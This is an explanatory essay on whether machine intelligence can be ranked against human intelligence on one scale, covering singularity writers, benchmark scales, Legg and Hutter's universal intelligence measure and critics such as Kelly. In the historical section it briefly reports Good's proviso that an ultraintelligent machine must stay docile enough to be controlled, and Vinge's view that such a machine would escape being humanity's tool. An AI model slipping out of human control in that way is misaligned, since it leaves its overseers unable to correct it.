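# Is machine intelligence a matter of quantity or of kind? How AI is measured against humans, and what the idea of a singularity assumes

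## The question and its terms

Comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence usually means giving people and AI systems the same tests and seeing who does better. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this at the end of August 2026 in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which scores AI models and groups of people on four separate abilities. On science questions the best models came out above every human group, committees of experts included. On abstract puzzles, where the test-taker has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, human experts still led. The science gap is not small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the best model got about 95% right, against 81% for people with PhDs in the relevant field. (The researchers add that such questions mostly reward breadth of recall, which is some way from doing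 science.)

Is a model like that more intelligent than a person? If intelligence is one quantity, the question has an answer, and we only have to decide how much the science and the puzzles each count. If it isn't, there may be no answer. Most writing about a "singularity" or "superintelligence" assumes there is one, and describes human intelligence as a mark on a line that machines approach and then pass. Critics reply that no such line exists.

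### Where the idea of a singularity came from

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician and a colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned these three steps into a formal argument. At least for the computers of the time, Good compared machines and people on more than one scale. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he credits machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

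In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces in part. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He later explained that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future, but that in his own version the cause had to be technology creating something smarter than human. Vinge's version therefore raises the question of how to measure intelligence, while von Neumann's could be true whatever intelligence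 turns out to be.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, explained how this might happen. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people adapt faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. They would also create still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, and included a proviso that is often left out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso did not reassure Vinge, who thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of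 rabbits.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would take more than a higher clock speed. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge thought that most speculation relied on the weak version and that the strong one was the better guide to what would come. So an early and influential statement of the singularity already included the idea that an increase in quantity may not be what matters.

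The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near* is more specific about the cause: machine intelligence will have access to its own design and improve it in ever faster cycles, until "unenhanced" people cannot follow technical progress. Kurzweil put this in 2045 and wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, so "unenhanced" is an important word here. (Vinge had already named very close links between people and computers as one possible route to the singularity.)

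Most later writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote it from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that performs far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Like Good's definition, it compares people and machines domain by domain, so on its own it needs no single scale. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject the single scale, also quote a passage in which Bostrom describes a machine rising from far below the human baseline to rough parity, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and then vastly beyond that. That passage is hard to read without picturing a single scale.

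By 2025, two of the best-known people in the industry were placing the singularity in the present. Elon Musk posted on 23 February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", borrowing the term for the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he meant the point where artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, went further that June in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also wrote that AI systems were smarter than people "in many ways", and called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that both men said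 in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

It is difficult to say what would show them right or wrong, because the word "singularity" is no longer tied to any one test. Vinge's singularity is a break that nobody can see past. Altman's happens "bit by bit", while daily life still feels manageable. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes the event horizon to be the arrival of a system that can improve itself without human help. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that nobody has built one, since existing systems improve particular components under human direction.

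### Two questions, and three meanings of "kind"

People who argue about machine intelligence often confuse the question of whether intelligence is a single quantity with the question of whether machines will surpass people. Answering one does not settle the other.

Someone can believe that intelligence is one quantity and still doubt that machines will have more of it than people. Vinge allowed in 1993 that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain and the singularity might never come. Someone can also reject the single quantity and still expect machines to surpass people. A professional decathlete who beats an amateur in all ten events is the better athlete under any points table, because the table only matters when each athlete wins some events. The psychologist Gary Marcus, replying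 to the two executives in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects that "intelligence is multidimensional" and doubts that there will be one magic moment. His objection is a fair reason to doubt a single moment, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to doubt that machines will pass people on one dimension after another.

The phrase "different in kind" hides a similar muddle, because people use it for at least three things.

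The most modest difference in kind is a different pattern of abilities. A system may be very strong where people are weak and weak where they are strong, as in the results from August 2026. Test scores are enough to establish such a difference, and later scores could show that it has disappeared.

Whether a machine has a different inner mechanism is a separate question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "outwardly familiar" if it acts like us on tasks that take intelligence, and "inwardly familiar" if it does so by the same underlying cognitive processes. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both answer 56 to seven times eight, but nobody thinks they get there the same way. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. Differences in mechanism do sometimes affect behavior. Researchers can alter an image in ways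 that no person notices but that make an image-recognition program mislabel it. One explanation is that the program relies on real features of the image that human eyes do not pick up. But a machine could match people on every test and still work quite differently inside, so answering the question requires studying its internal processes.

The boldest claim is that human minds are a different kind of thing altogether. In Klainerman's version, human thought depends on living in a body with hunger, pain, fear and desire, which cameras and mechanical limbs do not provide. It also depends on free will, self-awareness, and acts of imagination that leave no trace in the finished texts from which language models learn. Klainerman further doubts that the physical workings of the brain fully explain the mind. Test results have little bearing on such a view. Klainerman grants that many of the AI-generated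 mathematical results announced in autumn 2026 are correct without giving up the view.

### Scales and benchmarks

How strong a claim "more intelligent" is depends on the type of scale used. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have led by a second or by an hour. An interval scale also gives the size of differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50° and 68°, and the second number is no longer double the first. Multiples need a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and there the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

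Exam marks are mostly not a ratio scale, so a student with 80 marks doesn't obviously know twice as much as a student with 40. Adding 50 easy one-mark questions that both can answer would make the marks 130 and 90, a ratio of about 1.4, though neither student knows any more. Adding 20 hard ones that only the stronger student can answer would widen the gap from 40 marks to 60. Changing how much each subject counts can even reverse the order. Suppose Ann gets 9 out of 10 in algebra and 4 in essay writing, while Ben gets 5 and 9. Ben leads by 14 to 13, but if algebra counts double, Ann leads by 22 to 19.

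A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test AI systems. Benchmark scores have the same problems as exam marks, and comparing them with human scores also requires choosing which people to compare against. On GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than blind guessing among four options, while specialists scored 81%. A model that scored 50% would beat the first group but not the second. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that talk of "human level" often misleads, because the human baseline may come from a narrow population and because scores on different benchmarks often share no common unit. They propose anchoring the scale for each ability to the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed at a task.

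To make up for the missing common unit, the research group Epoch AI statistically combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, much as Celsius is set by the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that the index supports only comparisons between models, and that any index of this type reduces a varied set of abilities to one number. In an earlier post, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab questioned what a score of 2.54 even means among the raw scores behind the index.

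Claims about the singularity need different kinds of scale. Good's "better machines" seems to need only an ordinal one. Exponential growth means multiplying by a constant factor in each period, which requires a ratio scale, or at least an interval scale on which the gains themselves keep multiplying. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligence has no linear ordering, it can't be what is growing exponentially. Kurzweil's "billion times" needs a ratio scale, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises the claim as one about the total computing capacity that people produce each year. The multiple makes sense for hardware because calculations per second have a true zero. Applying it to intelligence requires the further premise that intelligence rises in proportion to computing, which Vinge's fast-running dog gives us reason to doubt.

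### Three views

On the single-quantity view, intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, by how much of one thing they have. A model that does better than people on science but worse on puzzles therefore has some overall place relative to a person, even if it is hard to find. On the difference-in-kind view, human and machine intelligence differ in pattern, mechanism or nature, so no single ranking is meaningful and it is a mistake to ask which is more intelligent. Superiority without a scale is the view that intelligence is not one quantity but machines could still surpass people in every way that matters. The August 2026 models had not yet done so, as they were still behind human experts on the puzzles.

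## The view that intelligence is a single quantity

People who hold the single-quantity view can agree that machines and people are good at different things, but they think there is a principled way to add the differences up. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call the view "Intelligence Realism" and break it into three claims: a single universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, science can discover that process, and researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Psychologists already have something like this for people, a general factor that summarises scores on many different tests. Extending the idea to machines requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't start from human test-takers.

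### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known single measure of intelligence. They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ-style score wouldn't work, because IQ only places someone relative to a group of people. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

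To make this precise, they borrowed a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do in training a dog. Almost any exam, game or job can be described this way, provided that somebody can specify when the reward comes.

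An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints it, while the record of a trillion coin flips almost always has a very high one. $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, and the sum runs over every environment in E.

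Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter weighted environments this way for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally if the sum is to stay finite. This means most environments must count for very little, but it doesn't determine which ones. The second reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person continues it with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for reasoning like that person, as Legg and Hutter intended. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial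 Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula.

The formula does rank simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. A program that also remembers its previous move would do better still, and one that plans two steps ahead would do even better. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit to past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter wondered whether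 people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

Υ has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one agent scores twice as much as another. It also has a ceiling, because the weights add up to at most 1. If a person scored 0.01, no machine could be more than a hundred times as intelligent, so Kurzweil's "billion times" would be impossible.

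Legg and Hutter deliberately made Υ depend only on what an agent does, so understanding and consciousness affect the score only as far as they change performance. They also left out efficiency, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. A less welcome limitation is the lack of a practical test. No program can compute K(μ) in general, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Hutter suggested sampling random programs as test environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

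### How the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the first environment has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and B gets 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. With the weights swapped, B leads by 0.75 to 0.41. A leads whenever the first environment has more than about 58% of the weight. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a single bit of program length can decide which agent leads. If the second environment takes one bit more to describe than the first, their relative weights are two thirds and one third, and A leads, whereas B leads if it takes one bit less.

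Oldenburg and colleagues point out that any such weighting already assumes that performances in different environments are comparable, which is part of what the critics deny. Legg and Hutter defend their weights on the grounds that they come from the mathematics of computation rather than from anyone's culture or taste. But the length of a program depends on its language. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine). Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

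Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad this can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They call the average of all environments under one admissible choice of weights a "universal mixture", written ξ. They allow a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 definition and count later rewards for less. In their central theorem, they prove that for every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history h consistent with π for which $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$, the only ξ′-optimal action is π(h). Here $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is the expected future reward of π after h. In other words, for any behavior that a computer can carry out, some choice of weights makes that behavior the best one, as long as its expected future reward stays above some minimum.

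It follows that for every computable π and every ε > 0 there is a ξ′ with

$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) > \overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$$

where $\overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'}$ is the highest score that any policy can reach under ξ′. Even an agent that does nothing can come within a hair of the maximum. Leike and Hutter also prove a result in the other direction. Take a version of AIXI that is optimal under ξ. For every ε > 0 there are weights under which it scores at most ε, while the best score is at least 1 − ε.

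Leike and Hutter prove the central theorem by constructing an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, the agent receives no reward ever again, which they call "hell". They give this environment most of the weight. An agent with those weights as its beliefs never has a reason to give them up, because everything it observes while following π looks the same as in a normal world, and it avoids deviating because it expects hell. The result about AIXI is simpler to prove. If AIXI's first move is "left", it is enough to put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where "left" leads to hell and every other first move leads to maximum reward.

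Weights also cannot be avoided by looking for an agent that does at least as well as its rival in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another in this way across all computable environments, because there is always some environment that rewards the one and punishes the other.

One reply in defence of the measure, which Legg and Hutter gave in 2007, is to allow only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between two simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Another reply is that nobody would choose the weights in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which come from machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require that the machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with few extra bits. The rigged machine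 comes close to meeting this requirement in one direction, since with ε at 0.001 it needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The proposal also leaves open which machine is the ordinary one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify natural machines mathematically by how easily they simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

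Genewein, Franklin and colleagues offer a more practical reply in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They note that theorists often regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, since any universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length. They think the choice may matter in practice, and they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. That seems workable, but it replaces the choice of reference machine with a choice of which sources are interesting, which depends on what people care about.

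So the theorem doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. A program that learns from its rewards will beat one that acts at random under any reasonable weighting. Comparisons are difficult when each system does better at something, as with A and B, or with a model that beats people at science questions but loses to human experts on abstract puzzles.

### Optimisation power and the line from mouse to Einstein

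Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure based on results. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world toward outcomes it prefers, and measures how small a target it can hit. The calculation counts the possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance that a random choice would have done at least as well. The agent's optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance. Suppose that route-planning software has 1,024 possible routes and picks the fourth best. A random choice would do at least as well once in 256 tries, and 256 is two to the eighth power, so the software has exerted 8 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million.

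With a unit like this, a chess program, a person and natural selection could all appear on one scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, compares this to information theory, where bits measure information consistently in very different contexts. But the calculation needs a preference ordering and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, and the answer changes with either. Adding 1,024 absurd detours to the list of routes raises the score for the same choice by the same software from 8 bits to 9. The review makes part of this dependence explicit by including a default distribution of outcomes, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing.

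The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard the target was to find. A reader's comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of checkers, which a program can now play provably correctly from the starting position. On the commenter's reading of the argument, playing checkers should then take no more optimisation power than water needs to run downhill. The commenter added that a problem that is easy for one mind can be hard for another, and wanted a more complicated measure of what makes a feat impressive.

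Yudkowsky also drew the best-known picture of the scale. *My Childhood Role Model*, his essay from May 2008, describes a diagram he often drew in lectures on the intelligence explosion. In everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because people only deal socially with other people. Yudkowsky calls that view parochial. He places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues to the right. On this scale, the human level is not a natural stopping place, and a machine that reached the village idiot's level would not have much further to go to reach Einstein's.

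Few people would dispute the order of the four, but the picture's argument depends on the distances between them, and comparing distances requires at least an interval scale. Nobody has placed a mouse, a chimp and Einstein on Legg and Hutter's scale or measured their optimisation power in bits. Some early readers imagined other distances. In one comment under the heading *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a reader allows that a person might see a larger gap between Einstein and the village idiot than between the village idiot and a chimp, and ends with "I don't buy the idea of intelligence as a scalar value". In another, a reader places even the mouse and Einstein close together in the space of brain designs, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. On a single line, an improving machine would pass Einstein only once, but by August 2026 models had passed human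 experts on some tasks and not on others.

### Prediction as the common core

People who hold that intelligence is a single quantity should be able to say what it is a quantity of. One answer is the ability to predict, which is mathematically equivalent to the ability to compress data. A program that gave the next letter a probability of one half needs 1 bit to record it, and one that gave it a probability of one eighth needs 3 bits, so better predictions make for shorter files. Proponents argue that predicting a text takes whatever knowledge and reasoning went into it. Spelling and grammar help with most letters, but to predict the last line of a worked sum, a program more or less has to do the sum. Since almost any subject can come up in writing, a system that predicted all writing very well would have to be good at many things.

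Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Matthew Mahoney, from 1999, to replace the Turing test with a text compression test. When they wrote, the best programs could squeeze English text to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can also use their general knowledge and follow an argument, managed about 1. So here a person and a machine do get scores in the same unit. The link with the Turing test is that a machine fails when it produces a sentence that would be improbable for a person. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would know which sentences are probable at each point. (Hutter also founded a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.)

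The case is stronger now that the most capable AI systems are first trained to predict text. Genewein and colleagues describe this stage, called pretraining, as an approximation of universal compression under limited resources that improves with scale. They also cite work showing that prediction could in principle account for most of what AIXI does, with planning and decision-making added on top. They say this lends some support to the conjecture that current methods can go quite far, but admit that the arguments are incomplete and that today's models are clearly weak at continual learning and robust planning.

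Prediction is also less vulnerable than action to Leike and Hutter's objection. A predictor with a strange reference machine makes a bounded number of extra mistakes, although the bound can be large if the machine is strange enough. Each mistake gives the predictor evidence against its starting assumptions, whereas an agent with strange starting assumptions may avoid the actions that would correct them.

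That advantage comes from leaving action out, and Legg and Hutter counted this against passive tests. They wrote that it isn't clear that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a lot about getting by in the world, but almost none of it would help in compressing an encyclopedia. In their view, success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". The choice of text also matters, because if one model predicts computer code better and another predicts poetry better, their order depends on how much of each the test contains, as it did for A and B.

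### Two restatements from 2026

*From AGI to ASI* is the fullest recent statement of this view to come from inside a leading AI company. Genewein and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum, with the Legg-Hutter score as the hypothetical measure, and describe three points on it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to beat such groups reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Universal AI, which is AIXI, lies at the far end of the continuum, and real systems can only approach it from below.

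Genewein and colleagues do not give anyone a score on their measure, and they say that they do not mean their use of it literally. They define AGI and ASI by comparison with people across many tasks, as Good and Bostrom did before them, so someone who rejected the single scale could keep both definitions. The continuum does provide an argument that there is a great deal of room above the human level, and some knowledge of the limit itself, such as the greatest possible efficiency in learning from data. It does not settle how real systems will move between the human level and that limit. Genewein and colleagues expect that the abilities of these systems may well be jagged, far above people on some tasks and below them on others.

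They also acknowledge the theory's limitations. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence. AIXI can't consider itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. (A 2025 extension addresses this.) An average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a system that has to work in this one. Researchers could restrict the average to tasks that people care about now or will care about in future, but under a strict restriction the theory would lose many of its proofs that AIXI is optimal.

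Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes a different quantity altogether. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no real help in predicting the other. Roughly, the measure shows how many different things a system can do for each bit it takes to describe it.

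Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, which gives a density of log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and needs about 70,000 bits, so its density is only about 0.0002. (Choi prints 0.00005, apparently from a base-10 logarithm.) The method taught in school needs the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying, 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of n digits, its density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.83 at 100 digits and 8.3 at 1,000. As the task grows, the table's density shrinks and the method's grows without limit, so Choi describes the table as memorising and the method as knowing.

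This measure neatly distinguishes generalisation from rote storage, but it is much less useful for ranking people and machines. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, far above the figure for a human brain in any one domain, because the brain takes so many bits to describe. Choi therefore says that the density's continued growth matters, not its value. But by that criterion the brain, a large language model, a chess engine and the school method for addition all belong to the same class, as systems that know. The density also depends on the domain and on the level of detail in the description.

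The measure doesn't depend on correctness either. A system whose answers were all wrong could have a density that grew without limit, and Choi would call it a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser. The measure also doesn't depend on a system's goals or how it got its abilities, so a program that learned to multiply from examples can score the same as one written by hand.

Choi and Legg and Hutter differ most clearly over a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine carries on any conversation by looking up stored replies. Choi calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and an intelligence density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Legg and Hutter consider the same kind of machine and write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by clever algorithms or by a gigantic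 table. If the table let it succeed in a wide enough range of environments, it would be highly intelligent by their definition. Choi regards the two measures as complementary. Intelligence density measures what a fixed mechanism can do within one domain, and the Legg-Hutter score measures the capacity to come up with a suitable mechanism for each new environment. On that reading, there are at least two quantities to measure, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

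## The view that machine intelligence differs in kind

Together, Choi's measure and Legg and Hutter's already split intelligence into two quantities. People who think machine intelligence differs in kind divide intelligence much further, and they don't think anyone can combine the parts into a ranking. Some point to machines' uneven abilities and others to how machines work inside, while a few deny that today's models are minds at all.

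### No ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. (The essay is also on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.) If intelligence had only one dimension, biologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by it, and they can't. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks of every mind as a bundle of such abilities and of machines as new bundles, some of which already beat us at something, as a calculator does at arithmetic.

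In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a later post on The Technium, Kelly compares intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until they split it. He asked ChatGPT to draft a table of the elements of cognition, and it listed 49. But a compound can still be measured, since one glass can hold more water than another. Kelly's argument works only if different minds have the elements in different proportions, so that a mind with more of one has less of another.

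His reason for expecting this is the engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The essay relies heavily on this premise, because without it a machine could lead on every dimension, like the professional decathlete. But the rule applies best to a single device on a fixed budget. A language model that can call a calculator program can get its arithmetic right without writing any worse.

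Kelly often calls machine minds alien. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that "alienness" can refer to several different properties. Kelly's examples illustrate two of them. The squirrel and the calculator have a different pattern of abilities from ours, while the aeroplane flies by a different mechanism from a bird, with propellers and a fixed wing. The aeroplane is a poor example of something we can't compare, because we can easily compare its speed with a bird's.

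The essay makes four further claims:

- Human minds are not general-purpose, and machine minds won't be either. A mind that does everything will lose to specialised ones.
- Cost will limit the copying of human thought. Any computer can run any computation if it has unlimited memory and time, but real computers have neither. Kelly thinks that very humanlike thought would need something like brain tissue, and people can already make a human in nine months.
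- No dimension of intelligence is infinite, and people may already be near the limit.
- Intelligence is only one ingredient of progress. Cells grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider. Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism".

Kelly's claim about limits has held up worst. He defended it by writing that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially and that its output was not, "no matter how you measure it". He said much the same in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), written in November 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since found exponential growth in one measure of output, a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in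 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Kelly could reply that a time horizon isn't intelligence, and that the gains are uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. These results support Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions, but not the claim that no measure of output grows exponentially. His suggestion that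 people might already be at the maximum is also hard to maintain for science questions, on which the best models now outscore committees of experts.

The claim about general-purpose minds is also harder to defend now, because language models are broad systems and Kelly himself rates them very highly. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (The Technium, early 2026), he wrote that their "book-smartness" greatly exceeds what people can do and that one model can supply a whole country of PhD-level experts. He still considers them incomplete minds, because they have a poor sense of the physical world and do not learn from their mistakes on the job. His position is more moderate than it was in 2017, since he now makes the comparison he had called meaningless, but separately for each mode of thought.

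Progress in AI has tested Kelly's other two claims less. The leading systems don't try to copy a brain, so they provide little evidence of what a copy would cost, and experiments on living cells still take calendar time. In 2017, Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and put the chance of some kind of singularity above zero.

### "Human-level" and the missing weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. They argue against what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow AI to general intelligence at about the human level, and then to superintelligence. In this model, a chess program ranks below humans even though it beats us at chess, because it can do nothing else. The ranking therefore depends partly on breadth, and someone has to decide how much weight breadth gets.

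Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the human-level mark shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people revise it after machines reach it, as they did with chess. It is vague because there is no single way to score general ability. Someone could list every type of mental task, weight each one, test a system on all of them and combine the results into one score, perhaps with a heavy penalty for incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56, but another list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different number. The mark is unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard. A standard based on some other kind of mind might emphasize our tiny working memory, or how quickly we forget what we have learned.

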